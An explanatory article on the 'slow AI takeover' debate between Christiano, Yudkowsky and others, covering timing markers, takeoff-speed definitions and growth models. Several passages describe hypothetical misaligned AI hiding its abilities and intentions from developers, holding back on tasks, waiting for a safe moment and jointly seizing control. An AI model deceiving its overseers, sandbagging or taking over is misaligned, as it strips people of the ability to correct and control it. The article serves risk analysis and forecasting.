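# Slow AI takeover: the case that humans lose control only years after AI runs the economy

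## What is being timed, and the short-interval view

Slow AI takeover is a hypothetical scenario in which artificial intelligence first becomes part of how business, government and the armed forces ordinarily run, and humans lose control of their future only some years later. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), described this scenario between 2018 and 2023, largely in argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI smarter than people. In his picture, AI becomes able to overpower humanity, and does so, while the economy still looks much as it did before. "Slow" is relative: Christiano, in his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, expects years rather than decades, allows for months, and considers an abrupt AI coup quite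 possible. The gradual disempowerment paper by Jan Kulveit and co-authors (2025) also describes a drawn-out loss of control, but one without an AI revolt.

A takeover happens when AI systems that do not share human values come to govern the world, whether by force or by default. Disempowerment is broader and means that humans can no longer command resources or influence outcomes in any way that matters. A takeover would cause it, but so might a long series of individually sensible decisions to let machines do the work and make the choices. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest effects on the world to transforming it. A state, company or AI system has a decisive strategic advantage if it is powerful enough to impose its will on all other actors. A takeover does not require any single system to have this advantage, since many systems might be able to take over together even if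 none could do so alone.

### Four markers

How long humans have before they lose control depends on when one starts counting, and writers start at different points. Four markers cover most of the cases. Research automation is the point at which AI can do nearly all the work of AI research. Economic automation is the point at which AI does most of the economy's valuable cognitive work. Joint takeover capability is the point at which AI systems acting together could take control, whether or not they try. Irreversible loss of control is the point after which humans cannot regain control of their future. The slow account predicts the interval between economic automation and irreversible loss of control.

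Research automation and joint takeover capability are defined by what AI can do, whereas economic automation is defined by what firms and governments actually use it for. Regulation, procurement and habit can therefore delay economic automation even as AI becomes more capable. In the AI 2027 scenario, for example, the takeoff to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, lasts about a year and happens inside data centres. Scott Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) describes the world during this period as otherwise unchanged.

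The two camps therefore disagree about the order of the markers as well as their spacing. On the slow account, AI automates the economy before it is able to take over. Yudkowsky expects AI systems to become able to take over, and to do so, before that automation happens. If humans lose control when AI does a tenth of the economy's cognitive work, the interval between economic automation and loss of control never began, so it can't be described as short.

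Invented dates may help.

| Marker | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| Research automation | January 2030 | January 2030 |
| Economic automation | January 2036 | not before humans lose control |
| Joint takeover capability | June 2039 | October 2030 |
| Irreversible loss of control | January 2040 | December 2030 |

Story A takes ten years counted from research automation, four years from economic automation, and seven months from the moment when AI systems could have taken over. People who agree on the events could therefore easily disagree about whether the takeover was fast. Story B lasts eleven months from research automation and has no interval in the sense defined above. The same ambiguity already appears in Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), which describes what Yudkowsky expected in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson and gives a range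 from a few hours to a few years, "depending on what point you measured from".

Even the gap between the last two markers is disputed. For Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, MIRI's president, there may be no meaningful gap. *What if AI is developed only slowly, and it slowly integrates with society?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, places the point of no return at the moment when any collection of AIs could take the planet's resources for itself. That treats the ability to take over as equivalent to having done so, which is reasonable only if those AIs want to take over and nobody can disarm them before they do.

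### The argument for a short interval

Yudkowsky made the case in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), built with present methods, will kill everyone. He first argues that AI's capability will rise sharply. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, surpassed all human knowledge of Go after playing against itself for about a day, and Yudkowsky infers that AGI will not be limited by human ability or human learning speed. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) adds that, in about a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals in a match to never losing a match to the strongest. MIRI expects general ability to follow a similar course, partly because transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and partly because AI that can redesign AI would speed up its own improvement. On this view, AI is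 unlikely to stay long at the level of the best human scientists.

Go suits this argument because the game provides a perfect measure of success and allows unlimited practice. Language models have progressed differently. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *More Was Possible* (2025), points out that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein, but that it had spent a good while there.

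The short-interval view could still be right if progress is smooth. The textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, distinguishes continuity from speed and says that a takeoff can be both continuous and fast. Alexander gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper, but when it later goes from 66 to 200 in a year, society changes completely. Although the rate of progress is constant, nobody watching the economy would see much until the end.

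Fast progress alone would not put takeover ahead of economic automation. Yudkowsky also needs to claim that a sufficiently capable system with even a modest channel to the outside world could build up overwhelming power without relying on human infrastructure. His usual example in *AGI Ruin* is self-replicating nanotechnology, which the system gets started by paying or persuading people who do not know what they are working for. If that is right, joint takeover capability could arrive before AI runs factories, ministries or armies. Economic automation, meanwhile, has to wait for regulatory approval, which a takeover would not need. For this reason, Yudkowsky has suggested, seriously according to Alexander, that AI may end the world before self-driving cars are on general sale.

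This argument depends heavily on nanotechnology, or on something that could play the same part. A reader who thinks that new physical technology requires years of experiment and a large industrial base should expect joint takeover capability later, possibly after economic automation, even if they agree with everything Yudkowsky says about the speed of thought.

The next part of the argument is that a system that understands its own situation can behave in ways that mislead people, including about how capable it is, so observers cannot determine its capabilities by watching what it does. It would also have reason to wait until further growth added little to its chances of success. In Alexander's example, an AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would defeat humanity. Its best plan is to do nothing conspicuous for a year. During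 that year it would pass for a weaker system and add less to economic output than it could, which further delays economic automation relative to joint takeover capability. The AI in the book's fictional scenario behaves in roughly this way. According to AI in Context's comparison of the book with its own video retelling, the AI could solve a famous mathematical problem but chooses not to, because success would attract attention.

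*AGI Ruin* guesses that deception of this sort is about the median alignment problem of superintelligence in order of appearance. If so, around half of these problems will first appear after it, when AI systems may already be misleading the people who study them. Yudkowsky offers this as a guess made in ignorance, and it should carry no more weight than that. He also expects many of the problems to arrive together. He cites human evolution, in which contraception and other technology appeared in one late burst and broke the link between what people wanted and what natural selection had "trained" them for. Critics can fairly ask how far this single case resembles the training of a neural network.

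Engineers usually get difficult things right by first getting them wrong. Yudkowsky argues that this method fails at the level of ability where a misaligned system, one with goals its developers did not intend, can kill everyone. Developers can learn a great deal from weaker systems, but an error at that level would leave no survivors to try again. He calls the first attempt at that level the "first critical try". He also thinks a careful developer cannot simply decline to make the attempt, because about two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too.

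The book restates the problem as a gap between Before, when no AI or group of AIs has a realistic option of killing everyone, and After, when at least one does. All the testing takes place Before, but the results have to hold After. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a co-worker named Bob the mock dictator of a town to find out how he would behave as the real dictator of a country. Bob's neighbours are watching and can still throw him out, so the trial does not give him the choice he would have as a real dictator. Developers might try to persuade a weak AI that it has a real chance at power, and then train it to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI weak enough to fall for this is not the one whose behaviour the developers need to know.

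### What the book claims about timing

The sharp gain in capability and the concealment are reasons to expect takeover before AI automates the economy. The single decisive test is not a reason to expect this, because it would apply equally after AI had run the economy for twenty years without incident.

Yudkowsky and Soares now rely mainly on the test. They write that their predictions "are about endpoints, not pathways", and that integrating AI into society slowly would very likely still end in catastrophe. For all they know, dangerous AI might be six months away, or the field might stall for six years until someone has a new insight, which then takes another six years to mature.

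*Resources for Part II*, another page of the book's supplement, says the extinction scenario "isn't a prediction". Max Harms, an alignment researcher who defends the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), notes that the authors deliberately chose an AI that cannot improve itself much and reaches vast superintelligence only well after humanity has lost power. The book also says the story could have involved thousands of superhuman AIs around the world, all waiting until a change of strategy would succeed. Harms thinks Yudkowsky's own default guess is still a single early system that seizes everything, but the book does not insist on this. Its position on timing is therefore looser than the short-interval view, though it is no less confident about the outcome.

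Collier argues that if progress is continuous, people will get more than one chance to succeed. Without some radical break, she finds it hard to believe that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail. She notes that Yudkowsky denies that the argument depends on fast takeoff, but she disagrees. The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes a related objection in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). He sees a continuum between current AI and superintelligence, where the book draws a hard line. Harms replies to Collier that failures with weaker AI are lessons from an easier task, and compares the problem to deflecting an asteroid, where people can draw on everything they know about spacecraft but still get only one shot.

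Harms is right that gradual progress does not remove the decisive test. But how likely people are to fail it depends on how closely the systems that face the test resemble earlier ones, and on how long people have had to study those earlier systems. Several years of near-human AI at work throughout the economy would change both. To support its near-certainty, the book must argue that those years would not help enough, which is harder to do for a long interval than for a short one.

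### Takeoff speed and takeover speed

Part of this disagreement comes from two similar phrases. "Slow takeoff" is a claim about how quickly AI transforms the world. Christiano's version, as Alexander reports it, is that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. (It currently takes about 25 years to double.) This definition doesn't depend on who is in control. "Slow takeover" is the claim that years pass between AI automating the economy and humans irreversibly losing control.

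Either claim can hold without the other. Suppose world output doubles between 2031 and 2035 as AI spreads through offices and laboratories, and by 2035 AI does a third of the economy's valuable cognitive work. The systems then seize control together over a weekend. Takeoff was slow by Christiano's measure, but the interval never began because humans lost control before AI ran most of the economy. Alternatively, suppose AI goes from modest effects to running most of the economy within eighteen months, with no four-year doubling beforehand, but the systems do as people ask. Companies and governments come to depend on them, human skills decay, and fifteen years later people can no longer take back the decisions they have handed over. This is a fast takeoff followed by a slow takeover.

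The claims are related, because if weaker AI transforms the economy before stronger AI exists, economic automation is more likely to come before joint takeover capability. That order would leave at least some interval between the two.

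## Why weaker AI would change the economy first

The main reason to expect AI to transform the economy before it can overpower humanity is that, for most things, a slightly worse version is easier to make. Christiano (2018) applied this to AGI in *Takeoff speeds*. Many companies and governments will compete to build useful AI, so somebody will work out how to build a slightly worse AGI before anybody can build the real thing. The worse version would already be worth using, because it would bring almost as much economic growth and military power as the better one. By the time any system could overpower humanity, its predecessors should therefore have been at work in research and industry for a while.

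Christiano also argued from investors' incentives. If a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth somebody's while to raise half as much for an AI that could merely transform the world, because the investors would have had six months of enormous profits. Similarly, if one developer's AI would give it a decisive strategic advantage, a rival could have spent less, earlier, on an AI that gave it a smaller but still large military lead. Yudkowsky objected that this assumes every developer can control the most powerful AI it can build, which he doubts.

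In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a companion post, Christiano says the two sides disagree mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful AGI. He pictures AGI arriving in a world where "everything is already going crazy", while his opponents picture a world much like 2018, except that someone is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

### What counts as slow

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling begins. He also expects an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

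Output that grows at a steady annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. Doubling in *T* years requires annual growth of 2^(1/*T*) − 1.

| Output doubles in | Annual growth needed |
|---|---|
| 23 years | about 3% |
| 8 years | about 9% |
| 4 years | about 19% |
| 2 years | about 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

World output has lately grown by around 3% a year, so a four-year doubling would mean growth about six times as fast.

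The word "complete" means that the four years have to end before the one-year doubling begins. Without this requirement, practically every takeoff would count as slow, since a year in which output doubles is also the last year of a four-year period in which it at least doubled.

Suppose growth runs at 10%, 16%, 22% and 30% in successive years and only later reaches 100%. Output doubles over the first four years, so the takeoff counts as slow under Christiano's test. If growth instead runs at 3%, 5%, 10% and 30% and then jumps to 100%, output has risen by only 55% when the explosive year begins. That takeoff counts as fast, even though the year of 30% growth would have been a warning nobody could miss.

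Yudkowsky went through *Takeoff speeds* passage by passage in September 2021, before he and Christiano debated it on Discord, and said it misdescribed his side. Christiano had written that, on the fast view, growth accelerates from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky instead expected growth of about 5% a year until everybody dies, with no year of 3,000% growth. He also thought world output was an odd thing to watch, because it combines so many separate activities that it stays on trend whatever happens in one of them.

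Even when a takeoff passes the test, much of the four-year doubling may come before the interval begins. Christiano told Yudkowsky that he would look for the point where AI's output in a field matches people's, and then ask how long AI takes to become twice as impactful. He guessed about a year. Suppose people's contribution stays constant while AI's doubles every year. AI's share of the total then rises from a fifth to a third, a half, two thirds and four fifths over four years. The interval starts when AI passes the halfway mark, two years into the four.

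Other estimates of this period are similar. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* discusses Tom Davidson's economic model. He estimates about three years between AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, and he thinks "slow takeoff" is a misnomer.

### Would anyone have built the worse version?

A worse version comes first only if somebody bothers to build it. Yudkowsky said Christiano's argument assumes a world without "secrets", the investor Peter Thiel's term for important truths that people could know but few do. In such a world, everybody knows the path to AGI and knows it will be profitable, and money is already flowing into every promising part of it. In the real world, Yudkowsky argued, somebody might spend a billion dollars on the crucial method before anybody else had spent a hundred million.

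His examples were the Wright brothers, who were a tiny part of the effort then going into transport, and AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor. By his account, a team of about 15 people built AlphaGo using Google's chips, while other companies were investing billions in other kinds of software. Even a trillion-dollar AI industry would not settle the matter for him, because the system that ends the world could be a strange prototype outside the industry's main work.

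Christiano replied that big jumps happen where few people are working. Go programs improved by about one stone (the game's unit of handicap) a year from 1980 to 2015, with very little investment, and then a large laboratory took up the problem. He conceded that his best guess put DeepMind's programs about ten years ahead of the earlier trend. But he argued that a newcomer can't get that far ahead in a field that has already absorbed trillions of dollars of research. The first aeroplanes had to get much better before they mattered, and by then an industry was making them.

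This is a good answer for AI built along the main line of development, but it depends on spending growing steadily. Christiano acknowledged this, saying his view would move toward Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

The historical record gives him qualified support. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, a summary of part of the 2021 debates, describes a search for sudden technological jumps by Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. They found ten large, well-supported jumps in 38 historical trends, but they had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so ten in 38 is not a base rate. Nuño Sempere tried to estimate the base rate and got 24%. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, thought the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5%.

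Several of the jumps were in things that hardly mattered. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells more than 40 kilometres high, six times the previous record, but achieved little militarily. Other jumps came when a technology crossed a threshold. The first aeroplane that could cross the Atlantic non-stop was far faster than any ship, but one that could fly only half the distance would not have shortened the crossing at all.

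Christiano calls nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his argument. Shah replied that the bomb rested on entirely new physics, which gave people a reason to expect a jump before they had built a bomb, and that he saw nothing comparable in AI. Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought that counting past inventions was the wrong method, and that people trying to predict what the first atomic bomb will do should study chain reactions rather than the first steam engine or telescope.

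### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky thinks human evolution shows that intelligence has a threshold of this kind. Animals gradually became more intelligent over hundreds of millions of years without much changing, and then one lineage went from stone tools to spacecraft. Alexander points out in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that the step from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and the step from chimpanzee to human each multiplied the number of neurons by about four, but only the second led to the conquest of the planet. Yudkowsky infers that evolution selected for some very general ability because it helped in chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, and that the same ability turned out to be enough for nuclear engineering. If AI has to cross the same threshold, the slightly worse version may resemble a chimpanzee and have little economic value.

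Christiano regards this argument as the best one for fast takeoff, but still weak. Evolution selected for individual reproduction, and the ability to do science or accumulate culture was almost a side effect. Small changes might therefore have made chimpanzees far better at technology, even though evolution was not selecting for that. AI developers have every reason to make such changes because they select for usefulness directly, so an AI at the chimpanzee's stage would be far more useful than a chimpanzee. Christiano thinks this AI would almost certainly have been enough for a decisive strategic advantage in the world of 2018. On his account, it is survivable because the world will already have advanced by the time it arrives.

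Yudkowsky answered that evolution was not optimising humans for usefulness either, yet they became general enough to do almost anything. He also argued that brain size cannot be the whole explanation. Elephants' brains weigh three or four times as much as people's, and large dinosaurs could have supported bigger brains more easily than early humans could. Since neither developed technology, he concluded that human ancestors must have had better mental algorithms, which made a larger brain worth having.

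Christiano agreed that algorithms mattered but placed most of the improvement earlier. He argued that brains had been growing faster and faster in both primates and birds, and that chimpanzees are already exceptionally clever. This would be a strange coincidence if everything important happened after the chimpanzee and human lines split. Yudkowsky then said that his view does not require a major innovation after the split, though he expects there were many smaller ones. That makes the example weaker evidence for his case that a sudden jump can come late.

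Human evolution is still awkward for Christiano's view, because even a gradual transition may be short. Alexander notes that humans evolved from chimpanzee-like ancestors in seven million years, a small part of the 500 million years of animal evolution. The same proportion of AI's history since 1955 is about one year, which is too short for a four-year doubling of economic output. Alexander acknowledges that the comparison is forced, and Christiano eventually persuaded him not to give the chimpanzee evidence much weight in either direction.

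### How long is "before"?

Yudkowsky could accept that a worse version always comes first without accepting that it comes much earlier. He said that an almost critical nuclear pile existed an hour before the first critical one. He complained that whenever Christiano writes "before", he means five years before without saying so, when the premises are equally consistent with five days.

The nuclear comparison also explains why he expects self-improvement to start abruptly. A chain reaction dies out if each neutron in a pile leads on average to 0.999 further neutrons, but keeps growing if the average is 1.001, even though the two piles are almost identical. Similarly, AI that is slightly too weak to keep improving itself might be almost identical to AI that can.

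Christiano answered that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is excellent at it. He suggested that one could in principle plot how long each AI would take to improve itself explosively without human help, and he guessed that this time is falling by about half each year. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI able to do it in two years would come before one able to do it in two hours. Two years is 8,760 times as long as two hours, or a little over thirteen halvings, so at Christiano's rate the two-hour AI would arrive about thirteen years after the two-year AI. By then, the two-year AI would long since have finished improving itself.

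Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of AI progress who took part in the debates, suggested that Yudkowsky and Christiano really differed over how long the first AI capable of explosive self-improvement would need to achieve it. Early AI could never do so, however long it had, so at some point the required time drops from infinity to a finite number. Yudkowsky thinks it drops to a small number, while Christiano thinks it drops to a large one and declines from there. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement. Neither man had direct evidence about how large the first finite number would be.

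Cotra also said Christiano basically believed that AI would take a couple of years to go from subhuman to superhuman. Alexander reports that Christiano gives fast takeoff a probability of about one third.

### Regulation and the economy

In the 2021 debates, Yudkowsky extended his point about regulatory approval beyond self-driving cars, arguing that developed countries already turn down large gains. Scientists can design a vaccine in a day but then spend years getting permission to sell it. He also argued that flawless machine translation would not increase trade or migration much, because language is not the main barrier to either, and that a car that drives itself well in 99% of situations is economically almost worthless. He could imagine a period of three months to two years in which strange, half-brilliant AI systems existed, but he thought nobody would let them build houses.

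Christiano and Cotra thought Yudkowsky was looking at the wrong industries. They expected explosive growth to start not in housing or healthcare but in factories, semiconductors, solar panels, robots, mining equipment, power lines and data centres, where companies mostly sell to other companies and regulators interfere less. Some countries might refuse to build these things, but it would be surprising if all of them did. Yudkowsky partly accepted this. He said that if AI could contribute to every stage of chip manufacturing, with no bottleneck that needed people, that would be a larger part of runaway self-improvement than he usually pictured.

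This answer preserves the claim that AI transforms something before it can take over, but the transformation is smaller. Christiano guessed that computer hardware and software, including the research behind them, will make up 10% to 20% of world output when AI takes over the work of improving AI. The rest of the economy might still rely on people for most of its thinking. That world would have reached research automation, or be close to it, but not economic automation.

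Rules that keep AI out of the economy but not out of the laboratory therefore delay the start of the interval without making it longer. Christiano's view implies that such a delay can be dangerous. He told Yudkowsky that a hard takeoff is very likely if, for reasons unrelated to what AI can do, people refuse or are unable to use it to speed up AI research, and then one day change their minds. They would release several years' worth of unused ability at once.

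### What Christiano disputed in 2022, and what he conceded

Christiano replied to *AGI Ruin* in June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a long list of both. He says he mostly states the disagreements without arguing for them, so they are better evidence of what he believes than of whether he is right. Three of the disagreements directly concern the order of events.

Christiano denies that "AI smart enough to improve itself" is an important threshold. He expects AI to improve AI by doing research and development much as people do, and to get better at it gradually. By the time it can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to speed up alignment research a great deal. If that is right, safety researchers would get more done in a year late in the process than in a year now, though they would not have more years to work. Christiano grants that AI help does not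 eliminate the problem.

He also rejects Yudkowsky's view that AI would hide its abilities while it waits. Developers train AI with stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to improve its performance on the training tasks. If those tasks reward impressive work, an AI that deliberately holds back will score badly, and training will tend to remove whatever made it hold back. So before any AI can develop nanotechnology, people should see AI do something slightly less impressive.

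This argument is fairly convincing about abilities that developers train for and measure. It has less force against an AI that shows all its technical skill and hides only its intentions. Yudkowsky had argued the year before that an AI able to conceal 95% of what its actions meant would do nothing suspicious, for fear of getting caught, whereas one certain of concealing everything would act. People would therefore see no small rebellion before the large one. But such an AI could still do a great deal of useful work in the meantime, so the economy could still change first.

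Christiano thinks Yudkowsky's nanotechnology story describes what would happen if somebody were magically handed an extraordinarily powerful AI. He expects that by the time an AI could overpower people with nanotechnology, other AI systems would have either radically advanced human research or killed everybody "in more boring ways". Only the first possibility supports the case for a slow takeover. If weaker AI systems can kill everybody by cruder means, AI systems would jointly become able to take over earlier than in Yudkowsky's example, and perhaps before they automate the economy.

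A related passage is more favourable to the slow account. Christiano expects AI to transform the world well before it understands most of the world better than people do, simply because it is fast and cheap. He originally wrote that AI would also make human contributions to alignment obsolete by then, but he retracted this after Shah objected and agreed that people might still have a good deal to add.

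The post's list of agreements is shorter than its list of disagreements but covers timing in more detail. Christiano expects the world to become unrecognisable within years, or possibly months, of AI having a large impact. He thinks AI could easily go from doing a tiny minority of intellectual work to doing a large majority within a few years. He expects no strong technical hurdles around human level, and little time between weak AI and very strong AI. There may be no clear alarm beforehand, and an abrupt coup would leave people little opportunity to resist.

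He then considers whether putting AI in charge of armed robots would bring such a coup sooner. He says it might, but the difference in timeline between a world where AI controls everything, including robots, and a world where AI is only involved in research and development "seems like it's less than a year". This could mean the time it takes to get from the research-only world to the other, or how much sooner a coup would come if people gave AI control of the robots. On either reading, keeping AI out of the army and the wider economy would delay a coup very little.

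Readers have mostly treated the post as a rebuttal of Yudkowsky. One later reviewer on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, wrote that most people working on the problem held beliefs closer to Christiano's. Another, in December 2023, traced the dispute to disagreements about takeoff speeds, "prosaic" alignment (aligning AI built with roughly today's methods), and how to conduct such a debate. That division is fair, and it means much of the post is not about timing. Someone could accept nearly all of Christiano's criticisms and still expect AI to take over quickly.

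The post offers modest support at best for the interval itself. It gives reasons to think that AI will be doing valuable research before it can overpower humanity. It does not argue that AI will be doing most of the economy's cognitive work by then, and the remark about research-only AI suggests that AI might not be. The forecast of years rather than decades describes how long AI takes to transform the world, and that transformation may be largely over when the interval starts. The post is consistent with an interval of a few months, an interval of two or three years, or no interval at all.

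A ten-year gap between AI running the economy and AI taking over would need a further explanation. AI progress might stall for a long time just above the level needed to run the economy, but Christiano expects no such stall. Without one, the AI systems that already do most of the work would have to become able to take over and then not do so for years.

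## How fast AI could spread, and how AI-run research shortens the interval

Slow adoption postpones the start of the interval, when AI comes to run the economy. The time it takes to build factories, power plants and robots can postpone the end, when humans lose control, because AI systems that still need people to keep the electricity on have a reason to leave those people in place. AI research done by AI brings the end closer, since dangerous abilities arrive sooner. Something that slows AI down therefore doesn't always lengthen the interval, and can even remove it.

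### Slow adoption

The best-known case for slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did, with people in control throughout. In their account, after AI methods improve, companies still have to turn them into products, people have to start using the products, and organisations have to change how they work to benefit from them.

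Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned their buildings around many small motors and retrained their workers. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, which did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it.

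Business surveys up to 2025 fit this picture. In the second quarter of 2025, two and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, about 9% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. Spending on AI has nonetheless grown fast. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eight times in early 2026. But Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at roughly $50 billion for two months. That is less than 0.05% of world output, though AI work may be worth much more than its price. A firm can also spend a great deal on AI without handing over most of its thinking.

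Suppose AI able to do most of the economy's cognitive work exists in 2030, and AI systems become able to take over in 2034 and immediately do so. If firms and governments hand that work to AI by 2031, the interval lasts three years. If they take until 2038, the takeover comes first and there is no interval, so slow adoption leads to the kind of takeover Yudkowsky expects.

Adoption lags lengthen the interval only if they delay AI's ability to take over more than they delay economic automation. This could happen if AI systems needed positions inside armies and ministries before they could seize them. Narayanan and Kapoor draw a related distinction between an AI system's capability and its power to affect the world, which people can choose to limit. Slow sales might also delay AI's ability to take over by leaving developers unable to pay for the next generation of models.

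Developers might also slow adoption, because research and paying customers compete for the same chips. A company that expects large gains from automating its own research may keep its best systems in-house and charge outsiders more. Adoption could then stall just as AI's abilities were rising fastest.

### Factories, power plants and robots

AI can do cognitive work from a data centre, so economic automation does not have to wait for robots, but a takeover might. AI systems that killed or alienated the people who maintain power stations, mines and chip factories would soon stop running unless they had machines to replace them. If a takeover does have to wait for those machines, most of the years spent building them would fall between AI running the economy and humans losing control. This is a better reason than slow adoption to expect a long interval.

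Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project and co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, thinks a robot workforce could be built quickly. He told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that superintelligent AI would need very little time to learn to control robots, and that manufacturing enough of them would be harder. Car factories could be converted to make them, he said, since cars and robots use similar parts and materials. Until there were enough robots, millions of people could do the physical work, with AI watching through their phones and telling them where each part goes.

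Factories installed about 542,000 industrial robots worldwide in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, while carmakers build around 90 million vehicles a year. If carmakers used a tenth of that capacity to build robots instead, at one robot for each car, they would produce more than fifteen times as many robots as factories installed in 2024. The robots would also have to be good enough to do the work. In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

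Kokotajlo goes further and suggests that a fully automated robot economy could in principle double in size every few weeks, because grass does, and perhaps every few hours, because algae do. He offers this as an upper limit, and it is little guide to growth in the early years. Unlike grass, which needs sunlight, water and soil, robots need copper, bearings, computer chips and a power supply, and the industries that provide these would have to expand too. New chip factories and power plants ordinarily take years to approve and build. Wartime urgency and better planning could shorten that a good deal, but nobody has shown that they could cut it to months.

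His phone-coached workers also weaken the argument for a long interval. If people will build whatever AI tells them to build, AI systems may be able to seize power long before robots can replace everyone. The AI systems would then still need human labour for some time after humans had lost control.

### The slowest part of the work

Speeding up most of a job leaves the rest of it to set the pace. Suppose a share *b* of the working time goes on things that nobody can speed up, and AI does everything else *s* times as fast. A job that used to take one year now takes *b* + (1 − *b*)/*s* years, so the overall speed-up is

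1 / (*b* + (1 − *b*)/*s*).

As *s* grows without limit, this approaches 1/*b*. If 5% of the work cannot go any faster, the whole can go at most 20 times as fast.

| Share that cannot be sped up | Rest goes 10 times as fast | Rest goes 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Economists use this argument about bottlenecks against forecasts of explosive growth. It also applies to AI research, where experiments have to run on a limited supply of chips. But even a low limit on the speedup is not always reassuring, because at 20 times the old pace, ten years of research take six months. Bottlenecks can keep dangerous abilities years away only if a large share of the research cannot be sped up.

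The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but in practice they do more of whatever has become quicker. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, applied this point to a figure from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. If coding had taken half their time, and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, code output could at most have doubled. An eightfold rise means that either the extra code needs less of that other work or much of it is worth less.

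A common alternative is the Cobb-Douglas model, in which more of one input can partly make up for less of another. If coding and other work matter equally, producing eight times the code with the same amount of other work multiplies total output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had plausibly more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's output, though he noted that others at METR disagreed. One reader replied that easier coding lets a team test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

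### When AI does the research

The main reason to expect a fast pace is a feedback loop in which better AI does more AI research, which produces better AI. Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

Software efficiency is the amount of useful AI work a developer gets from a fixed amount of computing power. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research anyone has done so far) doubles once. To double efficiency, researchers have to multiply cumulative effort by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. But each doubling also lets the same chips do twice as much research a day, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*)/2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the one before.

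With *r* = 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the last and takes 0.89 times as long, so progress accelerates. With *r* = 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research as the last and takes 1.35 times as long, so progress slows. If the first doubling takes three months, the rest go as follows.

| | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 2.7 months | 4.0 months |
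| Fifth doubling | 1.9 months | 9.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.1 months | 43 months |
| First four doublings together | 10 months | 20 months |
| First ten doublings together | 19 months | more than 13 years |

With *r* = 1.2, the model produces infinitely many doublings in about 27 months. No real software could do this, so the model must fail at some point. It assumes that AI does all the research, that the number of chips stays the same, that *r* never changes, and that training a new model takes no time. It also assumes that twice as much AI labour produces twice as much research, with no shortage of chips for experiments.

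That last assumption matters most. If research follows a Cobb-Douglas model that weights labour and experiments equally, and the supply of experiments is fixed, doubling AI labour multiplies research output by only about 1.41. Progress then accelerates only if *r* is above 2. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling would take 1.26 times as long as the one before. But better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the actual pace may fall between these cases.

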